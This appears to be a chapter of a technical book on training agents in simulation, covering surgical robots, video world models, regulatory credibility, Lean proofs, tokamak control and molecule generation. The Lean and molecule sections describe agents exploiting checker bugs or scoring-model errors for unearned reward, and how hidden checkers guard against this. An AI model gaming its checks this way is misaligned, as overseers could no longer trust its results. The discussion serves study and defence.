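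A monitor with good test results can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose the model stops fitting in one operation out of 1,000, and the monitor has the rates that Huang and colleagues measured, catching 95.6% of failures with false alarms in 2.5% of normal runs. In 100,000 operations:

- 100 have a real problem, and the monitor catches about 96 of them.
- 99,900 are normal, and the monitor raises a false alarm in about 2,500 of them.

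Only 96 of roughly 2,600 alarms, or 3.7%, are real. In general, if a fraction p of operations have a problem, and the monitor has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1−p)f).

Laboratory tests contain so many failures that they make a monitor look more reliable than it would be where failures are rare. When Thompson and colleagues used the change in positional disagreement as their signal, 19 of 23 requests for help (83%) were justified. If one operation in 1,000 had a problem, only about 0.4% of the same monitor's requests would be justified.

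At that rate of problems, Huang and colleagues' monitor would need a false-alarm rate just under 0.1% for half its alarms to be real. Their way of setting the threshold can guarantee 0.1% only with at least 999 successful runs, and they used 19. Requiring both cameras to raise the alarm removed all the false alarms in their 80 successful runs, but detection fell to 45.6%. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.7%.

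These rates are for whole runs. A monitor that checked ten times a second, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check, would average six false alarms in a ten-minute run.

A team can accept more false alarms when each one does little harm. A robot can take new images and replan often with little disruption. Calling a surgeon is more disruptive, and Thompson and colleagues point out that a needless call can cause a failure elsewhere by drawing the supervisor away from another patient. A surgeon who has answered 26 false alarms for every real one may also respond more slowly to the next alarm.

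## Surgical robots trained on simulated patients

Surgery is one of the hardest settings to simulate because soft tissue stretches, tears and bleeds, and every patient's anatomy is different. Researchers use simulators anyway because an untrained policy can't practise on patients. Even trials on animal tissue need ethical approval, a freshly calibrated robot and someone to reset the scene after every attempt.

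### What a simulated patient contains

SOFA, which Scheikl and colleagues used for their tissue-pulling agents, is a general framework for soft-body physics. SurRoL and ORBIT-Surgical offer practice tasks for the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical robot. SurRoL can represent tissue as a set of moving points, while ORBIT-Surgical divides it into finite elements. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues point out in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) that engineers have to specify each material's properties in such simulators, which makes it hard to cover the variety of real tissue.

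Newer simulators include more of what happens in an operation. Ou and colleagues simulate a suction tool that removes fluid particles, a curved needle that pulls thread through soft tissue, and tissue that changes as heat coagulates it. Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026) write in *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* that bleeding, smoke from electric cutting tools and reflections from wet surfaces are still difficult to reproduce in physics-based simulators.

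A simulation can look realistic even when much of it is guesswork. Oh, Yee and colleagues (2026) turned a one-minute recording of a rabbit's abdominal organs into a simulator in which two robot arms remove the appendix (*Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints*). They had to guess whatever the camera couldn't measure.

| Feature | How the simulator handles it |
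|---|---|
| Shape of the organs | The camera sees only the front, so the program assumes a rounded back |
| Stiffness | Published values for each organ, not measurements from this animal |
| Attachments between organs | The camera can't see them, so the program fixes about 42% of the tissue points in place |
| Grasping | The program ties a small piece of tissue to the gripper, which can't slip or tear it |
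| Cutting | The program checks that the blades close through the tissue, but the organ stays in one piece |

Oh and colleagues tied the tissue to the gripper because friction didn't work. In 15 simulated lifts, friction alone never held the appendix, while the tie held it in 13 and the calculation broke down in the other two. Making the appendix much stiffer would have let friction hold it, but the tissue would then have behaved wrongly in every other interaction.

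Oh and colleagues also simulated five lifts that a surgeon had performed in the recording. The simulated appendix was typically 11.8 mm out of place, compared with 14.2 mm if they assumed that it hadn't moved. Assuming that every part of it moved exactly as far as the gripper gave an error of 5.9 mm, half that of the simulation. Making the simulated tissue 32 times stiffer barely changed the result. They suspect that the error came from the attachments, which the camera couldn't see.

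Oh and colleagues do not claim that the simulator is biologically realistic. They use it to screen policies before trying them on real equipment. A full episode with both arms and camera images runs at 0.007 times real speed, so one minute of surgery takes more than two hours to compute. An agent that needs millions of attempts has to train in a much simpler simulator.

### Taking over a retractor

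In open surgery, the surgeon often pulls tissue aside with a hooked instrument called a retractor, which an assistant then holds still. In *SimRetract*, Wang and colleagues used a simulation without soft tissue to train a robot arm to do the assistant's part. The robot has to grasp the handle beside the surgeon's hand without shifting the retractor, because even a small shift can let the tissue slide back.

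In the simulator, the retractor is a rigid object, and the surgeon's hand is modeled as a spring that gives way when pushed. A shapeless blob hides the hooked end, as tissue would. A scripted program with access to the retractor's exact position generates the demonstrations. The program had 432 possible grasps for each of 500 retractor positions, and only 5.89% of them passed the simulated physical tests. Wang and colleagues made the gripper's pads slippery so that a badly aligned grasp would fail in simulation, even if friction might have made it hold in reality.

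The researchers kept 500 successful demonstrations and added 1,000 "recovery" demonstrations. For each recovery demonstration, the program moved the arm 3–8 cm off course partway through an approach and recorded a new path to the retractor.

The policy is π₀, an existing general-purpose robot model that Wang and colleagues trained further to imitate these demonstrations. It receives colour and depth images from a camera on the robot's wrist, with everything except the retractor blacked out. It also receives the positions of the arm's joints and the direction the retractor's flat side faces. The policy learns by imitation, so it has no reward to exploit, but errors in the simulator can still affect it because the simulator determines which demonstrations pass.

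For the physical tests, two surgeons each chose 25 retractor positions in a draped artificial abdomen (a phantom). The team photographed each position and recreated it for every policy. The robot grasped the retractor in 45 of the 50 trials and kept the tissue in place at handover in 39. It had never trained on real images or movements of this task. With only 50 trials, the true rate of successful handovers could be from about 65% to 87%.

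Wang and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time and tested each variant 50 times in simulation and 50 times on the real robot.

| Variant | Grasped in simulation | Grasped in reality | Tissue held in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No practice at losing sight of the retractor | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| No recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Half as many grasp positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
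| No information about the retractor's flat side | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| No blacked-out background | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| No smoothing of movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| No straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |

Success rates ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% on the real robot. Leaving the background visible lowered the success rate by six percentage points in simulation and 68 in reality. The simulated scene had no phantom, surgeon or operating room, so a policy that used the background was not tested on anything unfamiliar in simulation. With the background visible, the real robot missed the retractor 39 times, and in 29 of those cases it had touched the retractor or the surgeon's hand too early.

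The correlation between simulated and real grasp rates across the eight variants is 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Excluding the variant that could see the background raises it to 0.63. With so few variants, a single unusual one can change whether a simulator looks useful.

The simulator was even less informative about whether the tissue would stay in place. The closest simulated measure is how far the retractor's tip moves after the surgeon lets go. By that measure, the variant without a straight final approach did slightly better than the full method, with a median shift of 5.5 mm against 6.7 mm, but in reality it held the tissue less than half as often. Most of its misses happened because the robot touched something before it was ready to grasp.

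Recovery demonstrations helped much more with holding the tissue than with grasping it. The number of grasp positions seemed to matter more than the number of demonstrations, since 500 demonstrations at 500 positions led to more real grasps than 750 at 250.

The full method worked less well on retractors it hadn't trained with. It held the tissue in 64% of trials with a retractor that had a similar flat handle and in 50% with a round-handled one. The tests were also easier than real surgery in some respects, because the surgeon held still while the robot approached. The robot has no collision-monitoring software, and Wang and colleagues say future versions need it, along with a safe way to stop and return control.

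### Catheters in simulated arteries

Wang and colleagues cite two earlier transfers from surgical simulators to real robots. Scheikl and colleagues used reinforcement learning to pull tissue aside, and Yonghao Long's group used SurRoL to develop a 2025 system for keyhole surgery.

Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to procedures inside blood vessels. To treat some strokes, a doctor pushes a thin wire and a tube called a catheter from the groin up to the neck, then uses finer instruments to remove a clot from the brain. In *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for the first stage, from the groin to the neck. They built simulated arteries in SOFA from scans of 15 patients, then trained the agent on ten and tested it on the other five. The agent used TD-MPC2, which learns a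 world model and uses it to plan short sequences of movements.

They then tested the agent in a transparent plastic copy of one patient's arteries, with an X-ray machine to track the instruments.

| Route | Success in simulation | Success in the plastic arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Groin to the top of the descending aorta | 94% | 5 of 5 |
| Aorta to the left carotid artery | 38% | 0 of 5 |
| Aorta to the right carotid artery | 52% | 3 of 5 |
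| Further up the left carotid | 38% | 5 of 5 |
| Further up the right carotid | 66% | 4 of 5 |
| All routes | 58% | 17 of 25 (68%) |

On average, the agent did slightly better in the plastic arteries than in simulation. But two routes each had a 38% success rate in simulation, and in the plastic arteries the agent always completed one and never completed the other.

The real trials were also easier in two ways. The plastic arteries came from a patient in the training set, while the simulated tests used patients the agent had never seen. The agent also had five minutes for each real trial, compared with only about 27 seconds of simulated time for each simulated test, although some of the extra time made up for the real robot being slower.

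The failure on the route to the left carotid is notable because the designers had included that route as a "superhuman" task. Even an expert couldn't steer the straight-tipped catheter used in these tests around its sharp bend. An agent that succeeds there in simulation has either learned a skill that experts lack or found a flaw in the simulator. Robertshaw and colleagues think that differences in friction and instrument properties may explain why the agent's techniques failed in plastic. Five trials are too few to settle the matter, since an agent with a true success rate of 38% would still fail all five about 9% of the time.

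A specialist with ten years' experience tried the plastic arteries and confirmed that doctors would use a different catheter for this route, such as one with a slightly bent tip. A team that worked only in simulation might have kept training the agent instead of changing the catheter.

Robertshaw and colleagues also measured how hard the wire pressed on the artery wall. The force averaged 0.15 newtons and the peaks averaged 0.55, well below the 1.5 newtons that earlier research proposed as the force at which a vessel might rupture. But they measured these forces only in simulation, where the walls are rigid. The figures also depend on the simulated friction and stiffness, which they suspect were wrong on the left carotid route.

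Some researchers still test entirely in simulation. *A Prior Knowledge-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Enhancing Autonomous Guidewire Navigation Training* (2026) describes a method for steering a wire through branching liver veins. The simulated wire's stiffness and friction match those of clinical instruments, but every experiment took place in the SOFA simulator.

### Learning from real demonstrations

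A robot can avoid the simulator's errors by learning from recordings of people operating real equipment. Ji Woong Kim's group trained a robot this way in 2025 to perform the stage of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts two tubes. In the main test, the robot completed this stage on all eight pig gallbladders, which had already been taken out of the animals.

The approach needs a lot of skilled work. Zbinden and colleagues describe training data of 16,506 recordings of 17 smaller tasks, totaling about 18 hours, or roughly four seconds each. The recordings include corrections as well as smooth successes. In *SimRetract*, a program generated every demonstration, and the surgeons spent their time on testing.

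Recordings of real tissue show how it stretches and slips without anyone having to write equations, but they cover only the situations people recorded, and a policy can still fail in others. Su and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on 600 real demonstrations with needles and artificial tissue, and it still often failed.

### Video models as test patients

Simulated images can also be a problem for training. When Oh and colleagues added 1,009 demonstrations from their simulator to a policy's training data, its performance on the real robot didn't improve. Further tests suggested that the main cause was how the simulated scene looked. A world model that generates video from recordings of real surgery should look more realistic, and several groups now use such models to train or test policies.

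Zbinden and colleagues built a simulator for testing surgical robot policies. Their model takes a camera image and the robot's next 12 movements, and generates the 12 images that should follow. The policy then chooses more movements based on the last image. At the end, another network classifies the video as a success or failure.

They used it to test six policies on four tasks with a needle, thread and a practice pad, then compared the results with ten real trials of each policy on each task. Success rates in the generated videos had a correlation of 0.76 with the real ones but were, on average, about 15 percentage points too high. In some videos, for example, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it.

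When people judged the videos, the video model trained without any failed attempts overstated success by 32.5 points, compared with 14 points for the version whose training data included failures. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other kinds of robotics. Models trained on expert demonstrations did well on expert movements but often generated the wrong motion for other movements. This is a serious flaw in a test environment, because a poor policy is most likely to make movements that no expert would.

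The original video model was too slow for a person to interact with in real time. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues trained a faster one, which generates about 160 images a second on a single graphics card. They tested it on the same four tasks with policies from the same three families. The table shows how well each model's results correlated with real success rates.

| Task | Slower model (2025) | Real-time model (2026) |
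|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Passing the needle between grippers | 0.66 | −0.39 |
| Pushing the needle through the pad | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Tying a knot | 0.73 | −0.24 |
| All tasks together | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The overall figure fell only slightly, but on two tasks, policies that did better in the real-time model tended to do worse in reality. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues link this to thin, overlapping objects. When a thread crosses over itself, for example, the model may generate a false shape for it.

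An overall correlation can be high just because some tasks are harder than others, both in the video model and in reality. A builder usually wants to know which policy is best at one particular task, so the correlations for single tasks matter more. But each of these is based on only six policies, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none reaches that level. The negative correlations are a warning, but they don't prove that the model ranks the policies in reverse order.

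Another measure is calculated from the pairs of policies that the video model ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, it is the largest difference in real success rate within any such pair that includes that policy. The average across policies was 10 percentage points for the slower model and 23 for the real-time one. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues conclude that their real-time model can't yet replace the slower one for testing fine two-handed work.

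Zbinden and colleagues also tested a single-camera version of Kim's gallbladder policy, which succeeded in seven of nine real trials and eight of nine generated ones. The close match is encouraging for a task with real soft tissue, but nine trials of each kind are too few to show that the model can be used to distinguish a good policy from a slightly worse one.

Other groups use video models for training. In *Cosmos-H-Surgical*, He, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated videos of a robot picking up a needle and passing it to its other arm, and used a second network to estimate the movements behind each video. A policy trained on this data and 5 to 20 real demonstrations predicted an operator's movements in 40 recorded demonstrations more accurately than one trained on the real demonstrations alone. The policy never controlled the robot in this test, so the result doesn't show whether it would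 pick up more needles or whether small errors would build up.

*Surgical WAM* (2026) uses one network both to predict future images and to choose the robot's movements. The network's predictions would be a poor test of its own policy, since the same mistake could affect both the movement and the predicted result. There is also no agreed way to check a surgical video model. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026), which presents a model covering nine kinds of surgical robot, calls quantitative evaluation "an open problem".

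### How regulators weigh a simulation

A company may include simulation results when it applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medical device. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a way to decide how much evidence is needed to trust a simulation. In a commentary with the same title on an earlier draft, Lenz (2022) quoted the agency's complaint that applications often lacked "a clear rationale" for trusting their models.

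The guidance builds on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers titled *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). Under the standard, the credibility a model needs depends on how heavily a decision relies on it and how much harm a wrong decision would cause.

Suppose a company uses a simulator to choose which of ten policies to try on a phantom. A mistake would waste some laboratory time, so a rough simulator may be good enough. If the company instead relies mainly on that simulator to show that a policy won't tear an artery, it needs far stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate.

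Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that its results match reality. A company could make its simulator solve the equations more accurately without bringing the results closer to reality. Oh and colleagues' simulator passed a basic verification test, since its falling objects matched the exact solution to four significant digits. Its 11.8 mm error on the surgeon's lifts is a validation result.

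ASME (2026) now calls the standard VVUQ 40, adding "uncertainty quantification" to the name, but its March 2026 catalogue still links to the 2018 edition. A new worked example uses a model to find which size of one part of an artificial knee is the worst case for a physical fatigue test. The model's role is fairly modest, because the company still tests a real part afterwards.

The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. The guidance would therefore cover a simulator like SOFA, but apparently not a video model trained on recordings of surgery. A company could still compare such a model with real trials, as Zbinden and colleagues did, but it would have to make its own case for the method.

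In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the Universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal trials of programs that control insulin doses. The simulator contained 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children who responded differently to food and insulin. A company could quickly test its program on all of them, but it still had to run trials in people before selling the program.

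Surgery would be a much harder case than diabetes. A diabetes program mainly adjusts the flow of insulin, and doctors can check the effect by measuring blood sugar. A surgical robot can touch, pull or cut tissue in many ways, and a camera may not show the damage. The diabetes simulator also only had to be a better guide to human patients than the animals it replaced, while a surgical simulator would have to compete with real tissue.

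### From simulator to patient

A surgical policy can be tested in stages before it is used on patients, starting in a simulator. There, a team can repeat an operation thousands of times and include situations that would be dangerous to create on purpose. But the results depend on how the team defines success. Oh and colleagues at first counted an attempt as successful only if the cutter's blades closed almost completely. Only 5 of 522 human demonstrations met that requirement. Depending on the threshold, between 0 and 62 of 576 simulated attempts by policies passed.

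Testing on a phantom adds real motors, cameras, lighting and friction. Such tests exposed the background problem in *SimRetract* and the failure on the route to the left carotid. Phantoms are usually made of plastic or silicone, and researchers may use the same one for every trial. A policy can do well on a phantom without being able to handle tissue that tears easily or sticks to an instrument.

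Tissue from dead animals adds natural variation between samples. Thompson and colleagues' simulation-trained policies often needed human help on chicken and beef. But such tissue doesn't move with each breath, and it has no blood pressure, so a vessel nicked by a robot doesn't bleed and the damage may look harmless.

Testing in a live animal shows how the body responds to the robot. Robertshaw and colleagues warn that pressing too hard on an artery can make it narrow or damage its lining, which can lead to a tear or a new blockage. Neither their simulator nor their plastic arteries could show these effects. An injury may also take hours to become obvious, so a trial that ends when the robot reaches its target could miss it.

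Patients have diseases, scars from earlier operations and unusual anatomy that healthy animals lack. In the first operations on patients, a surgeon can watch the robot and take over, which protects the patient but makes it harder to tell how the robot would have done alone. A few successful operations prove little about the failure rate, so the team would have to keep recording results long after the first patients.

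## Scientific designs and controllers found in simulation

A surgical robot trained in simulation can injure its first patient, but agents used in science more often produce something people can check before relying on it, such as a proof, a plan for a fusion experiment or a list of possible drugs. The check may take an hour of computing or several years of clinical trials, and it matters more when the simulation is less exact.

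### Proofs in an exact world

Lean's rules are exact, so AlphaProof's proofs have no sim-to-real gap. To build the agent, Hubert and colleagues first trained a neural network with 3 billion parameters to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics. They then trained it on some 300,000 steps from human proofs, each pairing a state in Lean with the tactic a person had used there.

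In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a program randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each statement. The network suggested tactics and estimated how long the rest of the proof would be, and a tree search tried the most promising tactics in Lean. The network then learned from the successful attempts. When a tactic split a goal into several parts, the return depended only on the longest part. For example, if one part needed 3 tactics and the other 10, the return was −10 rather than −13. This encouraged the agent to look for parts of similar difficulty.

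For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again for each one. A language model writes many variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof practises on them. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With extra training equivalent to 500 days on one chip, it solved 58.3%. At the 2024 contest, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry after two to three days of this training on each.

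This much training on a single case would be risky in an ordinary simulator, because it gives the agent more chances to find an error it can exploit. In Lean, the extra training can only help, provided the checker is sound and the formal statement matches the intended problem.

A larger agent now uses AlphaProof as a tool. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that this agent solved 9 of the 353 problems it tried from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the solved problems had been open for 56 years.

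On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

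The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof.

People may still not understand why the theorem is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide written with the help of AI. Its second version is 265 pages long and derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Readers can use the theorem without an explanation of why it is true, but they need one to adapt the method to another problem.

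### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker, like AlphaProof given a mistranslated problem, can't detect whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A short Lean version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An agent asked to settle this version could disprove it at once without showing anything about the actual theorem.

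The Riemann hypothesis was fairly safe from this kind of mistake. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

Other theorems are much harder to state. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is reasonable evidence, because a randomly garbled statement would probably be false, but it is weaker against an error that makes the statement easier to prove.

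In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its theorems, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume the code included the main theorem.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, shows how common such errors are even when experts review every entry. Its maintainers have corrected 291 statements that were unfaithful to their sources. They also audited a fixed set of 100 and found at least 14 that didn't match. Seven of these were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker statements are the dangerous ones, since an agent could get credit for solving a problem it hadn't solved. In some other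 cases the formal statement matched its source, but the source was wrong or had left out a condition.

Two proofs of the same theorem can also differ. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a written proof and a Lean proof, whose formal statement was essentially the one already in *Formal Conjectures*. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because a valid formal proof is enough whatever the written version contains. But anyone reusing a step from the written proof has to check that step separately.

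### Faults in the checker

The proof checker, Lean, is a program, and an agent could exploit a bug in it as Karl Sims's creatures exploited his physics code. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, although nobody has found a starting number that fails to reach 1.

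In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the error to the kernel, the part of Lean that makes the final check on every proof. The kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions, and the disproof used this gap to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. An out-of-date version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because a different bug, which its developers had already fixed, let through the part that the kernel hadn't checked.

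Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura gave a more encouraging account, reporting that a search with an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them.

Two proof checkers written separately will rarely fail on the same ordinary proof, but they offer less protection against an agent that can run both and keep trying until both accept. A team that trains an agent on one checker's verdicts could therefore keep a second checker that the agent cannot access, and use it only on finished proofs.

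Some faults lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for cutting up text that gave one result in Lean's logic and another in compiled code. The company's researchers used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The "proof" needs an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code, and Lean lists that option among the proof's assumptions. Rubinstein checked the same list for the Riemann hypothesis and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

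Lean now comes with a checker, con-leche, that has a proof of correctness. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, as long as the set theory behind it is consistent. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause errors, so con-leche's developers made a second version in another programming language. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

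Breitner, who led the work on these checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. But a false proof that passes earns the same reward as a real one, so the training itself does not discourage an agent from looking for such bugs.

### Controlling a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. If the plasma drifts into the wall, it cools and the experiment ends. Physicists can calculate fairly well how the magnets affect the plasma's shape and position, but predicting what happens inside the plasma is much harder.

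In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policy took in 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils, 10,000 times a second. The simulator calculated how those voltages would change the plasma's shape, position and total current. It didn't calculate how heat and current spread inside the plasma, so the team randomly varied the numbers describing these during training.

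The simulator was unreliable in some conditions, so the team reduced the agent's reward for approaching them and ended an attempt early if the agent reached them. This prevents the agent from earning a high score where the simulator is unreliable, but it works only for known weaknesses.

On the real machine, an ordinary controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the policy, which had no further training. The policy held plasmas in several shapes and, in one experiment, kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. This was a strong case of zero-shot transfer. The test was also relatively low-risk, because losing a plasma in TCV usually ruins little more than one short experiment. In a much larger tokamak, a sudden loss of the plasma can damage the machine.

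Later researchers turned to problems that are harder to simulate. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. A neural network trained on past experiments predicted how likely the plasma was to develop a tearing instability, and the controller was rewarded for keeping that likelihood low and the pressure high. Because the reward depended on the network's predictions, the controller could have learned to seek out conditions that the network wrongly predicted were safe. The trials on the real tokamak were therefore an essential check.

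In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues studied the end of an experiment on the TCV tokamak, when operators reduce the current and the plasma comes close to several kinds of instability. They built a model that combined simple physics with a neural network and trained it on 311 earlier experiments, only five of which were in the high-performance range that interested them most. They then ran many copies of the model with different settings and used reinforcement learning to find a plan that avoided the instabilities in most of the copies.

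On the real machine, the plans left significantly less current and energy in the plasma when it ended. The team also retrained the model as new results came in. In one test, they raised the plasma current 20% above the usual level and used the model's prediction to plan the shutdown, which succeeded. A prediction made before the experiment is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody can adjust the model afterwards to match. But 20% is a small increase, so this success doesn't show how well the model would work at twice the current.

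In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was building a new tokamak called SPARC. One aim was to use simulation to find ways of operating the machine before it first ran. A new machine has no past experiments to learn a model from, and no records from a baseline policy to use in testing a new one. Its first operators have to rely on physics and data from other tokamaks, and start with low-energy plasmas.

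### Molecules that fool the scoring model

Chemists can't calculate from basic physics whether a molecule will make a good drug, so they often train a model on known molecules to predict one property, such as whether a molecule blocks a particular protein. A second program, the generator, then searches for new molecules with higher predicted scores. It can find molecules that score well only because the model's predictions about them are wrong.

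Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, devised a way to detect this without a laboratory. They split the data on known molecules into two halves and trained a model on the first half to score the generator's molecules. They also trained two control models, one on the same half from a different random starting point and one on the second half. The generator had no access to either control. If it were finding molecules that really blocked the protein, all three models should have scored them highly. Instead, the score the generator was optimizing rose above the two control scores.

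The same researchers also showed how little some standard tests of molecule generators measure. They wrote a trivial program that had learned nothing about chemistry and simply added a carbon atom to a known molecule. It did very well on tests of whether a generator produces valid, new and realistic molecules.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, found that the gap between the scores came from the predictive models, not the generators. With more suitable predictive models, the generated molecules also scored well on the control models. Good control scores don't replace a laboratory test, however. The control models learn from the same kind of data as the predictive models, so they can all make the same error about molecules unlike any in that data.

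*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy that keeps the generator close to the models' training data. The goal is to find molecules that score well on several properties at once, each predicted by its own model. A prediction counts as reliable only if the new molecule is similar enough to one in that model's training data, and a molecule gets a reward only if all its predictions are reliable. If the required similarity is too high, no molecule may qualify, and if it is too low, the generator can exploit the models again. The method therefore searches for the strictest set of requirements that still allows high scores.

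The team tried this on possible cancer drugs and found molecules with both high predicted scores and high reliability, including an already approved drug. Finding that drug is encouraging because it works outside the model, but the result is less informative about new drugs. A rule that favours familiar molecules makes known drugs easier to find again, and may exclude an unusual molecule that would have worked better.

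Models of whole cells have a similar problem with evaluation. Biologists hope to use these "virtual cells" to predict the effects of changing a gene's activity, which would help them choose experiments or drug targets. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with simple methods in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. None of the seven predicted the effect of changing two genes better than a method that added up the genes' separate effects.

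This isn't exploitation, since no agent was searching for flaws. But the simple methods, like the program that adds a carbon atom, show that a respectable score can be easy to get. Adding the effects of individual genes can never reveal a pair that has a surprising combined effect, which is often what a biologist is looking for. If a search agent used one of these models to find such pairs, many of its best finds could be errors.

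### What picking the best does to the score

A search can mislead people even if the generator has no skill at finding errors. Suppose each candidate has a true merit M, and the model gives it the score

S = M + E,

where E is the model's error. Merit and error are independent and normally distributed around 0, and merit has a variance of 1. If a candidate's score is s and the error has variance v, its expected merit is s/(1 + v). When the variances are equal, half of any high score is luck. When the error variance is four times as large, four fifths of it is luck.

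The table shows what to expect from the candidate with the highest score.

| Candidates | Error variance | Highest score | Expected true merit of that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

The less accurate model produces higher scores but worse candidates, so someone who compared the two models by their best scores would choose the wrong one. The best true merit among 1,000 candidates is about 3.2 on average, and the less accurate model finds a candidate with less than half that merit.

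A more accurate model can improve the result more than a much larger search. With an error variance of 4, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million raises the expected merit by about 0.7, while keeping 1,000 candidates and reducing the error variance to 1 raises it by about 0.8.

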